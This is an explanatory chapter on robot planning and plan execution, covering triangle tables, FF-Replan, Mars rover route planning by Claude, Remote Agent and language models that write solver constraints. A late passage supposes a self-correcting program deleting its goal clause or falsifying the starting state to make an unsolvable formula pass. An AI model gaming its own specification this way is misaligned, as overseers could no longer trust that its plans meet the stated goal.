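PLANEX used a *triangle table* to find which facts the rest of the plan depended on. Comparing the whole state of the world with the plan's predictions would have been too strict. For example, if somebody shuts the door after the robot has driven through, the prediction that it would stay open is wrong but no longer matters.

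One of the examples in the paper is a plan for fetching a box from the next room. Without the facts that no later step needs, its table looks like this:

| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go through the door to room 2 | Robot in room 1; door joins the rooms | | |
| Step 2: push the box through the door to room 1 | Box in room 2; door joins the rooms | Robot in room 2 | |
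| Goal: a box in room 1 | The object is a box | | Box in room 1 |

Each row lists the facts that a step needs, sorted by where they come from. To continue from step 2, the robot needs every fact in that step's row, plus any fact in the rows below that neither step 2 nor a later step will make true. Here the only additional fact is that the object is a box. Fikes and colleagues call the block of cells holding these facts a *kernel*.

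PLANEX starts with the goal row and works backward until it finds a kernel whose facts all hold. It carries out the step in that row and then searches the table again. If someone brings the box to room 1 while the robot is on its way, the goal's kernel holds and PLANEX stops. If the robot fails to get through the door, the first kernel still holds and PLANEX repeats the step. If no kernel holds, STRIPS makes a new plan. The new plan often needs only a few extra actions to rejoin the old one.

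The table for "Red, Go" is even simpler. Working backward, PLANEX would stop if the robot is in B, drive forward if the door is open, and press red if the door is closed. The triangle table thus turns the solver's plan into a policy, the same one that the tabular learner found by trial and error.

PLANEX can also skip useless steps. If the solver returned the plan "Red, Red, Red, Go", PLANEX would detect that the door was open after the first successful press and go straight to the last step. It can change some details of a plan too, because the stored version leaves some names unspecified. If the plan takes the robot through a second room into a third and the door between them turns out to be locked, PLANEX may be able to send the robot through a fourth room instead.

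PLANEX looks up all these facts in the robot's stored description of the world, so it can react only to changes recorded there. It also always takes the step closest to the goal, which Fikes and colleagues call "a rather optimistic bias".

Nilsson (1985) later proposed in *Triangle Tables* that the tables be used in a general programming language for robots. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that two other ideas from that paper can still be used to learn policies that beat the state of the art in planning. The post is a self-described advert for the conference paper that makes this claim.

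### Ignoring chance and planning again

Three decades after PLANEX, planners had become fast enough to make a new plan when something unexpected happened. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that does this for problems in which actions have uncertain results. The program removes the uncertainty and gives the simplified problem to FF, a planner that can't handle chance. It then follows FF's plan until something happens that the plan didn't predict, and runs FF again from there.

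The first version of FF-Replan assumed that every action has its most likely result. For the button that works 80% of the time, this gives the original door formula. For a button that works only 40% of the time, the button never does anything in the simplified problem, so the planner finds no plan.

The second version turns each possible result into a separate action. The planner can then choose between "Red, which works" and "Red, which fails", and it chooses the first, though the executor presses the same button for both. This version finds a plan whenever some sequence of possible results leads to the goal, but it ignores how likely each result is.

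The first version won the probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition in 2004, where most entries used methods designed for uncertainty. A server simulated each problem, received one action at a time and sent back the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts. Yoon and colleagues later ran the second version on the same problems. The table shows how many attempts reached the goal.

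| Problems in 2004 | Most likely result | All results | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks and delivering boxes (14 problems) | 360 of 420 | 420 of 420 | 420 of 420 |
| Sorting files into folders | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Travel with steps that rarely succeed | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Driving, with a breakdown service | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Driving, with spare tyres on one route | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
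| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Blocks that may explode | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Over all 20 problems, the first version succeeded in 414 of 600 attempts and the second in 532. The planner that matched the second version in the first row used people's advice on how to solve such problems, and solved none of the problems in the other six rows.

The 2006 competition had 135 problems from nine domains. Yoon and colleagues didn't enter FF-Replan, but in their own tests the second version did better overall than any entrant. It succeeded in 77% of attempts on average, compared with 54% for the official winner, and came first in five domains and second in the other four. However, it sometimes took a long route to the goal. In the blocks domain it needed 73 actions on average when it succeeded, while a planner that solved every attempt needed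 37.

Yoon and colleagues called FF-Replan a baseline and hoped that someone would soon beat it. They didn't conclude that planners can ignore chance, and they attributed FF-Replan's success partly to competition problems that were too easy. If a robot drops a block, for example, it can pick it up again, so a planner that doesn't account for accidents loses only time.

### Dead ends

The same year, Little and Thiebaux asked in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007) when ignoring chance does real harm. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their answer as three conditions that must all hold. There must be several ways to reach the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one the robot takes. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal, and some choices that can still succeed must be less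 likely than others to lead there.

The door with the unreliable button has no dead end, because a failed press changes nothing. If a failed press jammed the door permanently, the robot would get through with probability 0.8, however carefully it looked.

Little and Thiebaux illustrate the danger with a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. She can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of falling and breaking her neck, or call for help, and then someone will certainly put the ladder back. Both versions of FF-Replan would have her climb. The first plans only for the more likely result, in which she doesn't fall. The second can use that result too, and climbing is the shorter plan. Replanning doesn't help, because once the executor observes the fall, no plan can reach the goal.

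The driving problem with spare tyres has the same structure. One route has spares at some places and the other has none, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. Another planner reached the goal in all 30 attempts, but both versions of FF-Replan reached it in only seven. In 2006 the second version succeeded in 82% of attempts at a similar problem, but Yoon and colleagues found that many of the maps didn't require a careful choice of route and that FF-Replan had been lucky on others.

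One repair is to give each possible result a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Climbing down safely then has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a penalty of zero because it always works. A planner that looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty will call for help. But this total reflects the probability of only a single chain of events. Suppose one action leads to the goal by either of two equally likely routes, while another works 60% of the time and otherwise kills the climber. The first action always succeeds, but each of its routes has a probability of only 0.5, so the planner chooses the second action.

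Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, developed another repair that outperformed FF-Replan on many problems. The planner samples many possible futures, each fixing in advance how every action will turn out. It then makes ordinary plans in these futures to evaluate the actions available now. On the roof, calling for help succeeds in every sampled future, and climbing succeeds in about 60% of them.

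This method can go wrong too, because the planner knows what will happen within each sampled future. Suppose one of two unmarked buttons opens the door and the other jams it, and chance decides which is which. The planner knows the right button in every sampled future, so walking up to the buttons seems certain to succeed, but the robot will have to guess. The method also requires a lot of planning for each decision. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, describe it as effective in many domains but "computationally very expensive".

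### Working out the whole policy in advance

A planner can also take the probabilities into account before the robot moves, and work out an action for every situation. For the unreliable button, let V(k) be the best chance of getting through a closed door with k presses left. A press works with probability 0.8, and if it fails, the robot is in the same position with one press fewer:

V(k) = 0.8 + 0.2 × V(k − 1), with V(0) = 0

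This gives 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992 for one, two and three presses, as before. By the same kind of calculation, the person on the roof has a 60% chance of success if she climbs and 100% if she calls, so under the policy she calls and never risks the dead end.

If the probabilities don't matter, an ordinary SAT solver can sometimes find a policy, as in the construction by Chatterjee and colleagues that Rintanen describes. Once the robot has stored the policy "closed: Red; open: Go", it can act without running the solver again. It still works in closed loop, because each observation determines which action it looks up.

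The main drawback of a stored policy is its size. Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so a table for 40 such facts would have more than a trillion entries, most of them for situations that never arise. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of ordinary planners' speed to searching only a small part of the state space, near the routes to the goal. A stored policy also becomes useless if the goal changes, whereas a replanner only needs a new goal clause.

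Some methods fall between storing everything and planning again each time. FF-Replan keeps a table of the states on its plans and the action it chose for each. It runs FF only when it reaches a state that isn't in the table, so it builds up part of a policy as it goes. A triangle table saves space by listing in each kernel only the facts that matter, so one row can cover a huge number of states that differ in other respects.

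### What the executor has to know

Even a perfect policy consists only of names for actions. In the door formula, "Red" is a variable, and the formula doesn't specify where the button is or how hard to press it. *Designing Agents* makes a similar point about a delivery robot, whose planner may describe the world as rooms, corridors and doors, and ignore how the wheels slip. But the robot may need to account for its size and steering angles to get round a tight corner.

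For each of Shakey's actions, STRIPS planned with a description of what must hold beforehand and what changes afterwards, and a separate routine moved the robot. The robot had no routines for opening or closing doors, but the 1972 experiments used descriptions of such routines, which Fikes and colleagues called "fictitious". STRIPS could therefore produce a plan that was correct by all its rules but that the robot could not carry out, such as one that required opening a door.

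The executor also has to decide when to stop trying, which requires knowing how often actions fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the electrician swapped the wires overnight, so that red never works. Otherwise, red fails one time in five. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the wires are the problem is about 20% after two failed presses, 56% after three, and 97% after five. An executor that knows the failure rate can therefore give up on red after a few presses and call the engineer. The original door formula can't be used to make this decision because it implies that red never fails.

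### Robustness without a new solver

The different arrangements can now be compared for the same room, with an unreliable button and at most three presses.

| Arrangement | When the solver runs | Chance of getting through | If somebody shuts the door in front of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red, Go" in open loop | Once | 0.8 | The robot gets stuck |
| "Red, Go" with a triangle table | Once | 0.992 | It presses red again if it has a press left |
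| Replanning after each surprise | At the start and after each surprise | 0.992 | The same, with a new plan |
| Stored policy | Once, on a larger problem | 0.992 | It presses red again if it has a press left |

Each of the three loops works from all four of the room's states, while the fixed plan works from only three. With a loop, the robot also usually recovers if somebody interferes. Definitions by effect require this kind of robustness, and an engineer can add it in the second and third rows without changing the solver's code.

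It would be odd to credit this to the solver alone. With the triangle table or the stored policy, the solver has finished before the robot first looks at the door, and what happens next depends on the camera and the executor. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the same textbook as the painting robot, defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting. A solver in a replanning loop is the reasoning part of such an agent. The definition also allows a person to provide the observations and carry out the task, so someone who looks at the door and types in what she sees can replace the camera.

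None of the three loops corrects the dynamics in the formula. If the electrician swaps the wires, even a robot with a perfect camera keeps pressing the dead button until it has no presses left, and the engineer still has to change the clauses.

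## Planners in service and who carries out their plans

In the door example, an engineer writes the formula, a solver finds the plan and a robot carries it out. Working systems divide these jobs differently. They also need somebody to approve a plan before it can do damage and somebody to notice when it fails.

### A route that people checked

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, ran the demonstration with Anthropic. Claude had no way of moving the rover, so its position was like that of the SAT solver that only prints its plan.

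A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. For 28 years, people have studied the terrain and marked a series of *waypoints*, places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude planned the drive using orbital images and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

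Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers specified that part of the route more precisely. Anthropic describes the changes as minor.

JPL's announcement goes too far in describing the route as made "without the input of human route planners". The map of the second drive in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that human drivers determined the first stretch from the rover's own photographs. It also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas in which the rover's self-driving software may choose a path.

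That software makes the rover more than an executor that follows instructions blindly. Maimone, Verma and colleagues describe its driving modes in *Roving on the Edge* (2026), and the modes correspond well to the difference between open and closed loop:

| Mode | What the rover does about obstacles | Distance by 11 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth regardless | 9.9 km |
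| Guarded | Checks the terrain and stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km |
| Avoid all | Checks the terrain and steers round obstacles | 31.9 km |

Maimone and colleagues put the share of autonomous driving at over 90%, but by these distances, the mode that steers around obstacles accounts for about 75%.

The rover can react to a rock, but people usually have to correct wrong assumptions about the terrain. In autumn 2024, its human planners expected a slope of 15 to 20 degrees to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. Instead, the wheels slipped badly and many drives stopped with faults. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side of the hill, inferred that the ground there might be less slippery, and eventually got the rover up that way.

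They had also once made a rule too strict. The self-driving software originally refused any slope above 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand. For two months in 2024, steep or rocky ground made autonomous driving impossible, and a team then relaxed some of the limits. In the door example, the equivalent would be deleting an unnecessary clause that had ruled out every plan.

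The checks before each drive are worthwhile because some mistakes can't be undone. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time. That is a forecast based on a demonstration of two drives, and the organizations that ran the demonstration also wrote the accounts of it. The drives show that a planner with no control over a rover can produce a usable route, at least when people check the route and the rover can avoid obstacles.

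### Remote Agent

NASA had already let software carry out its own plans in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technologies. Spacecraft operators normally wrote long, precisely timed lists of commands. For this experiment they gave Remote Agent goals, and it worked out the commands on board.

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe Remote Agent's four parts in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999). Each part has a rough counterpart in the door example.

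| Part | Job | In the door example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Selects the next goals and combines them with the predicted state of the spacecraft | Writing the clauses for the start and the goal |
| Planner | Searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints | The solver and the clauses for the dynamics |
| Executive | Turns the plan into commands, sends them and monitors progress | The executor |
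| Diagnosis program | Infers the state of the spacecraft from commands and sensor data, and recommends repairs | Working out why the door is still closed |

The planner was more similar to the SAT solver than Claude is. It used a constraint-based model of the spacecraft's activities and devices, according to a talk abstract from Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision*.

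FF-Replan runs its planner again whenever something unexpected happens, but Remote Agent tried less demanding remedies first. If a task failed, the executive could try another method or request a repair from the diagnosis program. It stopped, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan only if it could neither carry out nor repair the current one.

The team simulated four faults, which looked real to the software. In the first, the plan required switching off a camera, but the switch appeared to be stuck. The planner then produced a new plan that left the camera on and accounted for its power use. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), Remote Agent handled the other three by reactivating an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, recognizing that a strange reading came from a bad sensor and not from the device being measured,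 and switching to other thrusters when one was stuck off.

A real fault interrupted the experiment less than a day after it began. On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine. According to Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which reprinted a JPL notice, the component that issued commands had stopped while some other parts of the program kept running. The cause was a timing error in an exchange of information between two parts of the program. The error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

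This fault was in Remote Agent itself, unlike the simulated ones, which concerned the spacecraft's devices. One of its developers, Nicola Muscettola, credited the program with providing a list of possible reasons for the bug, but the scientists found the cause and decided it was safe to continue without a repair. By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. The team designed a new six-hour test for the rest, and Remote Agent planned and ran it on 21 May. Pandu Nayak, one of the project's managers, said that people on the ground would have needed days to write a new plan.

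Remote Agent carried out its plans without anyone approving each one first. People approved the software and the test scenarios, and they could stop it. All its communication with the rest of the flight software went through a separate program, which could cut the connection and shut Remote Agent down. Nayak and colleagues thought this control was important in persuading the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

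The managers' caution was reasonable, because a planner can produce sequences of commands that nobody has tested. The most realistic test equipment ran no faster than real time, and the team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one such system. The team therefore ran most variations on cheaper simulators and only a small selection on the realistic equipment.

### A schedule that changes sixteen times a day

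Perseverance has had a planner on board for much longer than Deep Space 1 did. As Chien, Francis and Gaines explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026), people on Earth originally set the times of the rover's activities in advance. On 5 October 2023, the mission handed this job to software called Onboard Planner.

Scheduling the rover's activities from Earth is hard because motors and instruments must warm up before use, and the warm-up time depends on the weather and the time of day. People therefore allowed generous margins, and the rover often finished early and waited. Onboard Planner uses the actual temperature, battery charge and progress to schedule heating, activities and sleep.

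Its task is narrower than the door solver's. According to slides from JPL (2022), the operations team writes a file that lists the activities, how they depend on each other and which are optional. In the door example, the engineer would write "Red, then Go, then take a photograph if the battery allows", and the program would choose the times.

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected, as Chien explains in the slides for *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025). A timer also starts it about once an hour while the rover is awake. Unlike Remote Agent, which replanned after failures it couldn't repair, it also replans when an activity goes better than expected. If an instrument warms up quickly, for example, an observation can start sooner.

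To save computing time, the planner never reverses a decision within a single run. Suppose the rover is free from eleven to one and has to fit in an hour of photographs at any time and an hour's drive that must start by half past eleven. If the planner schedules the photographs at eleven, the drive can't start in time. A SAT solver that searches systematically would undo that choice and schedule the drive first. The operations team therefore has to keep the planner's search order in mind. This design also let the developers prove that each run ends.

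By 25 September 2025, the planner had handled 384 plans over 656 Martian days and had revised its schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. The abstract of Chien's 2026 talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives the same average. Faults had never forced the mission to return to the old method. In an informal analysis of more than 300 days, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities it would have done anyway.

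These figures come from people who built or run the planner, and no identical rover is using the old method for comparison. But the gain is plausible, because a rover that detects when an activity finishes early can use time that a fixed schedule would waste.

JPL's engineers could check Claude's route as a single plan, but nobody can inspect every schedule that Onboard Planner might produce, because each small delay can lead to a different one. The operations team instead approves a list of activities and limits on how the planner may arrange them. JPL designed the planner's freedom in two stages. In the first, activities could move and change in length but had to stay in order. In the second, the planner could also reorder them and add optional ones.

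### Language models that write the formula

The planners on Deep Space 1 and Perseverance search within rules written by specialists, and good rules are hard to write. Szeider remarks in the tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that almost nobody can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, though everyone can describe one in words. A language model can try to translate such a description into constraints and leave the search to a solver.

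In one session that Szeider presents, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies the distances between them. The language model writes the constraints one at a time, and a program checks each before adding it. If a constraint is malformed, the program returns the position of the error so the model can correct it. The solver then finds a tour of 1,564 kilometres and proves that no tour is shorter. The model reports the answer in ordinary language.

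The language model can do better if it also receives the results of running its formulation. Szeider tested this on 101 constraint problems stated in words. The best fixed procedure, which did not let the model choose what to try next, solved about 70%. A system called CP-Agent solved all of them in each of three runs. In CP-Agent, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can write Python code, run it, read the result and try again, up to 28 times on a problem in these tests. In one puzzle, the solver could not handle the twenty-digit numbers, so the model reformulated the sum digit by digit, with carries.

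The perfect score was on constraint problems, not plans for robots, and came after Szeider had clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions and corrected 19 reference solutions. The 70% may not come from the same corrected set. On a sample of ten problems, other language models in the same system solved between 80% and 87%. Still, the gap between 70% and 100% is large, and Szeider attributes it to the feedback.

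The feedback catches some mistakes in a formula but not others. Suppose a language model writes the door formula from the engineer's description:

- If it writes a malformed clause, the checking program can reject it at once.
- If it writes that the red button never opens the door, the solver finds no plan at any horizon, which is a reason to look for a mistake.
- If it forgets that driving requires an open door, the solver returns "Go" and everything seems to have worked.

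Szeider would find the third mistake in his tests, because he compared every answer with a reference model. The engineer has no reference model of her room, so she would find the mistake when the robot hit the door.

Language models can also help a solver search faster. Szeider and colleagues had them propose *streamliners*, extra constraints that narrow the search but may rule out some valid solutions. With one of these, the solver took three minutes on versions of a golf-scheduling puzzle that it had not solved in ten hours without it. In the door example, "never press green" would be harmless until the electrician swapped the wires, and would then rule out the only plan. To avoid losing solutions this way, the researchers also run the solver on the original problem.

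The golf puzzle also helps distinguish what each program contributes. When the researchers renamed the golfers as zoo animals, the language models' suggestions were at least as good as before. When they replaced all the names with abstract symbols, the suggestions got worse. The language models apparently rely on what the words mean, whereas a SAT solver receives only numbers.

### When the program corrects its own formula

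CP-Agent rewrites its formulation based on what the code does. Similarly, a program could use a camera to observe what the robot does and then correct the formula, which would otherwise be the engineer's job.

Suppose the electrician has swapped the wires. The robot presses red, and the door stays closed. The program can add these observations to the clauses for the dynamics and leave out the goal. The solver then finds that no assignment satisfies the formula, because clause 9 requires the red button to open a closed door. An ordinary solver can detect that the model conflicts with the observations, but it can't identify what to change.

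The language model might suggest swapping red and green in clauses 8 to 11. The new formula fits the record, but so does one in which neither button works. The solver returns "Green, Go" for the swapped formula and finds no plan for the other. The program can only distinguish between the formulas by having the robot press green, so it now has a reason to act that is unrelated to its existing plan. If the door opens, it can discard the formula in which neither button works.

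Together, the solver, language model, camera and robot could then pass the rewiring test without the engineer.

Moving the corrections inside the system creates a new risk. The engineer knows which clauses describe the room and which describe what she wants. If the program may edit all 25, it can make an unsolvable formula solvable by deleting the goal clause, "inB(2)", and the solver will process the result like any other formula. It could also "correct" the starting state so that the door is already open. The engineer can prevent both by locking the goal clause and letting only the camera set the starting state. The program could still add a false rule about the room, but the error would often show up when the robot tried to follow the plan.

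Neither space planner goes this far. Remote Agent could infer that a switch was stuck, and Onboard Planner can use today's temperature in place of yesterday's forecast. Both update their information about the current state, but the rules they reason with come from people.

### Which part is the agent?

These systems make the division of labour easier to see than the door example does, because different people or programs do the separate jobs.

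| System | Who supplies the model? | Who plans? | Who approves? | Who executes? | Where does feedback go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance drives of December 2025 | JPL's data and experience, interpreted by Claude | Claude, with changes by JPL's drivers | JPL, for each route | The rover, which can avoid obstacles | To the rover during the drive, and to people afterwards |
| Remote Agent | Its developers | The planner on board | People, for the software and scenarios | The executive | To the executive and the diagnosis program |
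| Onboard Planner | Its developers and the operations team | The team chooses activities and the planner sets times | The team, for the activities and limits | The rover | To the planner, about 16 times a day |
| CP-Agent | The language model | The solver, for constraint problems | Nobody during the run | Nobody, since the answer is only reported | To the language model, from running the code |

What happens when a part fails or is replaced can show what that part does. When Remote Agent's command-issuing component stopped, the engine stayed on, so the rest of the program could not do that component's work. The executive could also carry out plans made on the ground, so people could replace the onboard planner, though they would take days to do what it did much faster. Space missions offer few such comparisons, and rarely under the same conditions, so they give limited evidence about what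 each part contributes.

This evidence leaves open which part to call an agent. Nayak and colleagues use the word for all four parts of their system together, in a sense close to that of a travel agent, because the software acts for operators who tell it what to achieve and rely on it to do so. Szeider uses it for a language model that decides for itself when to call tools, one of which is the solver. The program that searches for a solution is therefore part of the agent on Deep Space 1 but outside it in CP-Agent, although it does much the same work in both.
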